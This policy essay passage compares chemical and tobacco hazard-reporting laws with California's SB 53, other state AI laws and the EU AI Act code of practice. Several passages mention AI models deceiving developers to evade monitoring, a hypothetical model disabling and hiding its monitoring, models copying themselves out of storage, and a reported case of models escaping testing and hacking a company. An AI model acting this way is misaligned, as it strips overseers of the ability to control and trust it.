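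Honest confusion is still only a partial excuse. A company that was unsure whether to report a study could have sent it in, since the law has no penalty for reporting too much. In thousands of doubtful cases, companies instead kept the study in their files. Executives who expected little trouble for staying silent and much more for reporting had a strong incentive to withhold studies when in doubt.

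### DuPont and two chemicals

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. DuPont also knew that PFOA had reached drinking water near the plant. It did not report these findings to the EPA at the time.

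The EPA learned of them two decades later from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer whose cattle had died. Bilott obtained company papers through a lawsuit and sent them to the agency in 2001. In 2004 the EPA charged DuPont with failing to report. DuPont denied breaking the law and settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

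The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute, but it was less than a tenth of one percent of DuPont's annual sales. Twenty years of silence about a profitable product had cost the company very little in fines, although private lawsuits over the contamination cost it and its successors far more. No inspector had found the violation, and it might have continued indefinitely if the farmer had not sued.

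DuPont replaced PFOA with a related chemical, GenX, and this time it filed hazard reports with the EPA, 16 of them between 2006 and 2013, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). The reported studies showed that GenX caused many of the same problems in laboratory tests as PFOA, including cancer and reproductive harm. The filings began soon after the settlement, so the penalty may have changed the company's habits, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

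Filing the reports accomplished almost nothing for years. The EPA put them in its public database but seemed unaware of what they contained when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016. An agency employee said at the time that many such reports "do just get filed away". Meanwhile GenX entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. In October 2021 the EPA published assessments that found the chemical very toxic, based largely on the studies DuPont had sent years before.

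DuPont kept its PFOA finding to itself. It reported its GenX finding to the government, which ignored it, and the result was little different for the people drinking the water.

Section 8(e) reports have also led the EPA to act. Auer and colleagues count more than 20,000 reports between 1977 and 2016. In the late 1990s, such reports alerted the agency to PFOS, a relative of PFOA used in stain repellents. New studies found PFOS in people and wildlife around the world and showed serious effects in animals. After discussions with the EPA, the American manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and the agency then strictly limited the use of about 270 related chemicals.

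### Reports that the public could not see

Journalists could find the GenX studies because the EPA had posted them online. It posted 481 section 8(e) reports in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From January 2019 it posted only one, although it had received at least 1,240 more by late 2021. An agency spokesperson blamed a shortage of staff and money, and said that posting the reports was "a very manual process". Some of the staff who had posted the reports had moved to a project that lets companies track their own applications online, though the EPA denied shifting the money specifically for that purpose.

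The reports had also become hard to use inside the agency. Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the filings were going into a "black hole", an internal database that was difficult to search, and that staff did not evaluate them. The agency disputed this, saying that staff reviewed each submission for its degree of concern and routinely used the studies in risk assessments, but it conceded that the database could be cumbersome.

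Four years later, the agency announced that it had cleared a backlog of section 8(e) submissions (EPA, 2025). A team had reviewed more than 3,000 of them and flagged 920, nearly a third, as of high interest to other parts of the agency, which had not been receiving them. The backlog undermines the earlier assurance of prompt review. The EPA now sends its staff weekly alerts about relevant filings and automatically uploads the non-confidential ones to its public database.

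According to a review summarized by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), more than 25 percent of the section 8(e) notices that companies submitted to the EPA contained secrecy claims, and 80 percent of those notices claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. So in at least one notice in five, the public could learn that a chemical was dangerous but not which one. The EPA began to review such claims in 2010, and in November 2011 it released hundreds of health studies that companies had withheld as trade secrets, as SEJ's *EPA Releases 100s of Chemical Health Studies Claimed As Trade Secrets* (2011) reported.

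### The 2009 tobacco law

The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which also gave the FDA the right to see cigarette companies' research. Section 904 of the act, *Submission of Health Information to the Secretary*, first fixes the weaknesses of the 1984 law. Manufacturers must list every ingredient in each brand, including the tobacco itself, with its quantity, and must describe the content, delivery and form of nicotine in each product.

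The section then goes further than the rule for chemicals by requiring companies to give the FDA all documents developed after June 22, 2009 that relate to the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products. The FDA can also request older research, including studies on whether available technology could make a product less harmful, and can ask for marketing research. Companies don't have to decide whether a finding is serious enough to report, because the duty covers reassuring results as well as alarming ones. If this law had existed in 1963, Addison Yeaman's colleagues would have had to send the FDA the nicotine research that prompted the memo.

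In practice the FDA has asked for far less. When it extended its rules to e-cigarettes and cigars in 2016, it said that, for the time being, it generally did not intend to enforce the full duty to submit health documents against companies that handed over those developed between June 23 and December 31, 2009. Many e-cigarette companies did not exist in 2009. The FDA had chosen the same six months for cigarette makers in 2010.

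The law most directly inspired by the tobacco companies' concealment gives the government a standing right to new research on health effects, so it is odd that the government chose to collect only about six months of it. The choice is understandable, though, because a duty to submit every such document can overwhelm a regulator, and the FDA had to build its tobacco office from scratch.

### What made a duty work

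A reporting duty depends heavily on a clear trigger, and the triggers in the chemical and tobacco laws have opposite faults. Section 8(e) relies on a company's judgement of what "reasonably supports" a conclusion, which is why so many studies stayed in company files until 1991. The EPA got better results where it could replace that judgement with a test anyone can apply, such as a statistically significant increase in tumours. Section 904 avoids the judgement but brings in too many documents. A good trigger specifies particular kinds of result in advance, so that a company knows what to send and the agency receives an amount it can read.

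Someone at the agency then has to read the report. The GenX reports are the clearest evidence of this, because the company had submitted accurate information. Legislatures find it easier to create a reporting duty than to pay people every year to read the reports. The EPA's weekly alerts are an inexpensive improvement, but they help only if the scientists who get them have time to open the studies.

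Public access can make up for some of an agency's neglect. The Intercept found the GenX reports in the public database before the EPA had acted on them, and in 2019 it used the same database to identify 40 more chemicals in the same family with worrying results. After the EPA stopped posting reports, outsiders could no longer check them this way, so a failure inside the agency was much more likely to go unnoticed. Under the 1984 ingredient law, the public could not see the list at all, and officials could not match it to a product.

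The deterrent against withholding a report is roughly the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and the PFOA case suggests that both were low. Larger fines alone would not have brought the 1981 blood tests to the EPA's attention. The agency learned of them through a lawsuit, and could equally have learned of them from an employee with legal protection. The amnesty was more useful than its modest payments suggest, because it brought in studies that the agency had no other way of finding. SB 53's fines would also do little to deter violations that are unlikely to be discovered.

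### Does a duty to report discourage research?

Critics of mandatory reporting argue that a company that must report whatever it finds may decide not to look for hazards. Suppose a safety study costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that would cost the company $50 million in lost sales if the public heard of it. A clean result is worth $3 million in marketing. The company would gain an average of $1.7 million from the study if it could hide bad news, but lose an average of $3.3 million if it had to report it, so the reporting duty would lead it to skip the study.

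A duty to report only known hazards gives companies a reason not to look for them, and the chemical industry's behaviour is consistent with this. In the early 1980s, about half of the notices that companies filed before making a new chemical contained no toxicity data. The law required them to submit the data they had, but not to test. In 1991, companies complained that high fines discouraged them from auditing old files. This is weaker evidence, because the firms wanted lower fines and their complaint was about searching for old studies, not commissioning new ones.

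None of this shows how much research the duty prevented. Tests are expensive, and many companies would have skipped them under any rule. The fear of regulation should also have been fairly mild, because the EPA seldom used its powers under the act. GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had received test results on only 22 chemicals since 1976. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) reported that the agency had issued rules to control a total of nine chemicals. A company was therefore unlikely to lose its product for reporting a hazard.

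The tobacco companies are an awkward example for the objection that reporting duties discourage research, because they avoided research without any duty to report it. Fear of lawsuits was enough to deter them, and it deters companies whether or not they must report results, so a reporting duty adds to an existing incentive. The objection also assumes that a hidden study would have done some good. It can, if the company quietly fixes the product or if the papers come out in court decades later, as the tobacco papers did. But until then, people using the product gain nothing from results hidden from them and their regulators.

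Regulators have tried to reduce the disincentive by rewarding disclosure. In April 1995 the EPA announced lower civil penalties for companies that audited themselves, disclosed violations and corrected them, and EPA (1995) describes the consultation on making that policy final. The EPA used a similar incentive in a settlement with Hewlett-Packard, which it had accused of failing to notify it of a new chemical. The company paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other sites, with fines for any violations it found capped at $600,000. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the audit found enough violations to reach the cap. The cap limited the fines however many violations the company found, and the EPA learned of violations it had not detected itself.

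Discounts of this kind encourage companies to review information they already have, but give them much less reason to start a study that might reveal a hazard. American pesticide law addresses this problem by requiring a manufacturer to complete a prescribed set of safety studies before selling a new product. The manufacturer must also tell the EPA about harmful effects it discovers after the product is on the market.

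## What California's law obliges AI developers to disclose

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated AI developers much as American law regulates pesticide makers. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that strict rules should rest on evidence about what the systems could do. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about these risks.

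### The lessons California drew from tobacco and oil

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify". It argued that developers know their own models best, so the state should draw on their expertise while making sure outsiders can check their claims. The argument is based partly on the tobacco and oil industries.

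Bommasani and colleagues focus their discussion of tobacco on the first federal warning label, a single line on the packet. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that label and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts. Legislators made these decisions without seeing the companies' own evidence. AI developers now hold the fullest information about their models, so policymakers should be able to see it before they write the rules.

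On oil, they describe a 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk of burning more fossil fuel. Six months earlier, an engineer had warned the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". They conclude that independent experts should assess an industry's risks.

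The lesson from oil is weaker than the one from tobacco. Exxon published much of its climate research, so an outside assessor would mostly have confirmed what the field already knew. Exxon misled people through its advertising, which SB 53's ban on materially false statements addresses more directly than a disclosure duty does.

Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They warn that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available. They also wanted independent verification, but SB 53 contains much less of that.

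### Which developers have to disclose

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Any company that trains such a model has a few duties, but most of the duties that concern risk fall only on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

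A company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little therefore does not count as large. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations similarly objected to the revenue test, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The legislature instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025. Sparing small companies a burden is a sensible aim, but a company that can pay for a training run of this size is not a struggling start-up.

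Definitions based on computing power can quickly become outdated. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, starting by January 1, 2027, which only the legislature can act on.

### What the public sees

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the review that precedes a release or extensive internal use. They also include how the developer protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responds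 to incidents, uses outside assessors and makes sure its staff carry out the framework. The developer must also explain how it manages the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. A developer could probably satisfy the clause on outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to use them and usually does not.

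Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a developer could relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later.

The other public document is a transparency report, due before or when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which covers hazards. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outsiders took part and what else they did to follow the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, which they already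 tend to publish with a model.

These summaries are the nearest thing in SB 53 to a duty to publish hazard research, and cigarette companies never faced a similar requirement. The duty covers only assessments done under the developer's framework, so it may miss a worrying experiment that a researcher ran outside that framework. The developer also writes the summaries itself and does not have to show them to anyone outside the company before the model goes on sale.

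Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, although the attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation. Business groups objected to having to justify each redaction and argued that developers should not have to disclose confidential information at all.

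### What only the state sees

Large frontier developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public. Business groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal even confidential assessments from the agency.

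The agency also receives reports of critical safety incidents, and here the duty covers every frontier developer, large or not. The definition has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
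- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category requires developers to report a danger before it has done any damage. Late amendments narrowed some of the other categories to events that cause harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though the thieves could use the model for years. SB 53's employee provisions use a slightly wider definition that also covers thefts of weights that damage property.

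A chemical company has to report a worrying animal study to the EPA long before anybody falls ill, but companies kept thousands of such studies in their files because the rule was vaguely worded. SB 53 is clearer, because a death is much easier to recognise than a "substantial risk". However, most SB 53 reports will come too late to prevent the harm they describe.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it and can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the right to amend largely answers that. A harder problem is that SB 53 does not define discovery. The reporting period for chemicals begins when any employee capable of understanding the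 information obtains it. An engineer might notice odd entries in an AI model's logs weeks before managers agree that the model was deceiving them, and SB 53 does not make clear which date counts.

A developer's incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

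Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. Journalists could not search them as they searched a public EPA database, where they found DuPont studies of GenX that the agency had overlooked. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. It can also pass individual incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

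The internal-use summaries are even more closely guarded. Neither the annual report requirement nor the clause on sharing incident reports covers them, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help an attacker. But if the agency took no action on an alarming summary, hardly anyone outside it could tell.

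### A cigarette finding from 1963

Suppose a law worded like SB 53 had covered cigarettes in 1963, and a large manufacturer's scientists had concluded that its product was addictive and killed many of its customers. Addison Yeaman of Brown & Williamson did write that July that nicotine was addictive.

The law would require disclosure only if the finding showed a catastrophic risk. The danger of smoking was foreseeable and material, and the deaths exceeded the law's threshold of 50 many thousands of times over, but they did not arise from "a single incident", as the law requires. A smoker who dies after 30 years on a packet a day has smoked more than 200,000 cigarettes, and the next smoker's death is a separate event. A lawyer might argue that launching a brand is a single incident, but the law would also require the product itself to have done one of the things on the statute's list.

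A cigarette does none of these things, since it gives no expert help with a weapon and commits no cyberattack or crime. The clause about evading a user's control plainly concerns a machine that acts on its own, not an addictive product. The listed-cause test would exclude cigarettes even where the single-incident test did not. If a smouldering cigarette burned down a hotel and killed 60 guests, the fire would be a single incident with enough deaths to meet the threshold, but the manufacturer would still have nothing to disclose.

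Almost every duty in the law that concerns hazards depends on this definition. The exceptions are the duties to report a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that kills or injures someone, and neither could apply to a cigarette. The manufacturer could comply fully with the law while leaving addiction and cancer out of its framework and transparency reports, sending the state nothing and keeping the study secret.

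An AI developer could do the same with a harm that builds up across many users. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million regular users came to serious harm, 10,000 people would be hurt, and SB 53 would not require the developer to disclose a study showing it. Other laws address some of these harms. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), but its protections are for minors.

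The legislature had a reason for the narrow definition. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to concentrate on the risks that AI adds to those of earlier technologies such as search engines, and the causes listed in the definition are dangers that used to require a skilled human. That is a fair basis for a law about catastrophes, but it fits badly with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the transparency reports. The committee recalls how the tobacco industry hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer and presents the bill as a way to prevent such obfuscation, yet the same wording applied to cigarettes would have let tobacco companies keep that knowledge hidden.

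### A dangerous ability in an internal model

Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model and uses it only internally, to write code and run experiments. On January 10, its testers discover a clear catastrophic risk. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them without human help, well enough to cause billions of dollars in damage.

This finding meets the criteria that the cigarette study did not. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, one attack could do more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. The developer still does not have to publish a transparency report, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and lending it to outside testers does not count. The company's published framework describes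 how it handles risks from internal use in general, but contains nothing about this model.

The discovery is not a critical safety incident either, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the testers had instead caught the model disabling its monitoring during ordinary work and hiding it, the developer would probably have had to report that within 15 days.

The remaining requirement is the quarterly summary. If the last one went out on January 1, the next is due on April 1, 81 days after the discovery, or later if the developer has chosen a longer schedule. Even then, the developer might argue that the finding doesn't belong in the summary, because the law asks for assessments of the risk "resulting from internal use" and its testers measured what an outside attacker could do with the model. That argument seems strained when the model already works on the company's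 own systems, but nobody outside the company would know that it had adopted this reading.

If the company releases the model on June 1, its transparency report must summarise the assessment and the result, and the public learns of the danger after 142 days. If it never releases the model, the public may never learn of the danger. This is still a considerable improvement on 1963, when no official had any right to see Yeaman's evidence. The improvement depends on the Office of Emergency Services having staff who can recognise an important summary and act on it, and the EPA failed at that step with GenX.

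### The size of the penalty

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned false statement or breaks its own framework. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on that November. At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

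Earlier proposals set higher maximum fines. A previous version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million. SB 1047 would have fined a developer whose model caused harm up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have started at about $10 million and risen with the training cost.

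SB 53 also has no daily fine, whereas the possible penalty under the chemical law for withholding a study grew with each day of delay. The size of an SB 53 fine depends on how a court counts violations, and concealing a single incident would probably count as one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fine does not apply to them.

Business groups told legislators that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The statute partly addresses the first complaint by tying the amount to the severity of the violation. But the fine is too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size. Any real deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, or from the chance that investors and injured people would use the attorney general's evidence in their own cases.

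### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws on the same model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The differences below come mainly from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey that runs to June 2026, and Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

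| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | Optional, but developers must disclose any use of outsiders | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
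| Employee protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | No | No | No |

New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it before their bills were signed. Illinois kept it and became the first state to require developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York quick incident reports and an oversight office, and Illinois the audits. Companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere, as many did with Europe's data protection law. If they do, a developer that has prepared an incident report for New York within three days will have little reason to wait fifteen days to send one to California.

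Congress could replace these rules. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would write much of the states' approach into federal law and override other state law on the subject. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules.

### The dispute over starting with disclosure

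Supporters of starting with transparency point to how little outsiders knew. Bommasani and colleagues report that a 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce them. Experts disagreed about whether the worst dangers were months or decades away, and the science of testing models was immature. A legislature might easily have written the wrong technical rules in those conditions, but it might have acted too late if it had waited for certainty. Supporters argue that requiring disclosure first lets the state act early and gather evidence for the next law.

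*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds a year after it passed. Some risks that were hypothetical in 2025 have since been documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws, which suggests that a detailed rulebook from that year would already need revision. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the work on the 2025 advice and contributed to the 2026 report, has since joined Anthropic, which backed the bill.

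Senator Scott Wiener argued in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would make binding the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so that competitors would face the same rules. Anthropic told legislators that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it already published a framework and system cards and the law would require its rivals to do the same. Its argument is still sound, because a company that discloses a hazard may lose customers to one that keeps quiet.

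Critics reply that a law of this kind lets developers write their own rules. Compliance is easier for a company with a loose framework than for one with a strict framework, which can break the law by missing its own target. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They removed, among other provisions, a requirement for independent audits from 2030, the bill's main means of verifying what developers said.

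The advice behind the law partly supports its critics. Bommasani and colleagues offer pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked, and in each case the government told companies what to do. California's building code, for example, limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches rather than requiring builders to publish their approach to stairs. But engineers knew what made a stair safe before anyone wrote the code, and Volvo had introduced the modern seat belt nine years before the federal government required belts in new cars in 1968. Nobody could have written an equally precise safety limit for a frontier model in 2025.

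The critics' case is therefore stronger on procedure than on technical limits. In 2025, California could have required developers to test for each listed danger, let an outsider repeat the most important tests, and report any theft of model weights. It did not need to know what score makes a model safe, or settle any of the scientific disputes that supporters cite, to impose those duties.

### Calls to strengthen the law

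SB 53 appears to be unchanged since Newsom signed it, although pressure to change it grew quickly in 2026. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

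The legislature passed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, before its session ended on August 31, and Newsom signed both. On September 18, two years after vetoing SB 1047, he ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting proposals, released on November 18. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI systems that design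 their own successors.

In his announcement, Newsom accused the federal government of leaving AI regulation "up to the companies themselves". Much of SB 53 does the same, and the first proposal, that the state rather than the companies should set the baseline, amounts to accepting the critics' main point. Defenders of starting with disclosure can answer that the plan was always to pass a modest law first and add firmer rules once the dangers were clearer. The proposals are only recommendations, and most would need new legislation. A wider duty to report incidents might bring the discovery about the internal model to the state within days. None of the proposals addresses a harm that, like smoking, affects people one at a time.

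## What the EU's AI Act and code of practice oblige developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a dangerous AI model more broadly than California law does. It reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from a single incident.

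### A binding law and a voluntary code

*Article 55*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce those risks, and protect the models from cyberattack. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that sells in Europe therefore can't avoid these duties by testing its models elsewhere, as Philip Morris did with cigarette smoke in Germany.

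The four duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Providers of models released before then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 55 leaves much undefined, such as how quickly a company must report an incident to avoid "undue delay". Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Developers covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the code. Signatories can use their adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but it is not conclusive proof.

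The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list.

There is no fine for refusing to sign the code. A company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and gives up the lighter paperwork and legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories. It also avoids the code's fixed deadlines, which may be one reason not to sign. Refusing therefore has few immediate consequences, but the company would have to defend its own methods to a regulator that has already approved different ones.

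### What the AI Office receives

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts by requiring a framework similar to the one California's SB 53 requires. A signatory must set measurable levels of risk and describe the safeguards it needs at each level. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. It may not go on developing, selling or using a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. This is stricter than SB 53, but the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

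The company must send the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and at least about a week before the model goes on sale. At least once a year, it must also check whether it has followed the framework and record any breaches. This record is probably what a regulator would most like to read, but the code does not require the company to send it, so the AI Office will see it only if it asks.

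The Safety and Security Model Report, due when a model goes on the EU market, is more revealing. The company must explain in it why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Only national security law can justify redactions. A tobacco company with this duty could not lawfully have reported the study that pointed to green tea while withholding the ones on secondhand smoke.

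The code also makes it harder for developers to avoid bad news by not looking for it, a tactic the tobacco lawyer J. K. Wells had recommended. Signatories must assess every model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Their tests must be at least state of the art.

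Before release, qualified outsiders with no financial dependence on the company must also evaluate the model. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip this step if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company makes that comparison itself, partly from benchmark scores. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

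The AI Office does not approve models in advance. It can let a company acting in good faith deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version at once. The interim version gives the company's reasons for releasing the model but need not include the test results, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives them.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

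The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

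A company must report an incident if it suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause, even without proof. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent. The company must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it.

The code improves on SB 53 most clearly in its treatment of stolen weights, because SB 53 does not require a developer to report a theft until somebody is hurt. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property, and the code defers to the Act's definitions. A company could argue that a theft that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. A company that has not signed the code could make this argument more easily than a signatory,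 which has accepted a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

### What the public receives

Developers have to make very little of this public. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code sets no deadline for the summaries and does not require signatories to publish incident reports. Article 55 also requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets.

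Companies can therefore give a regulator raw test results without revealing them to competitors. The drawback, which California's internal-use summaries share, is that outsiders would have no way to notice if the AI Office overlooked an alarming result.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office could only engage with developers informally until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*.

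No regulator had this power over cigarette makers in the 1960s, when the Surgeon General's committee depended on whatever the companies chose to send.

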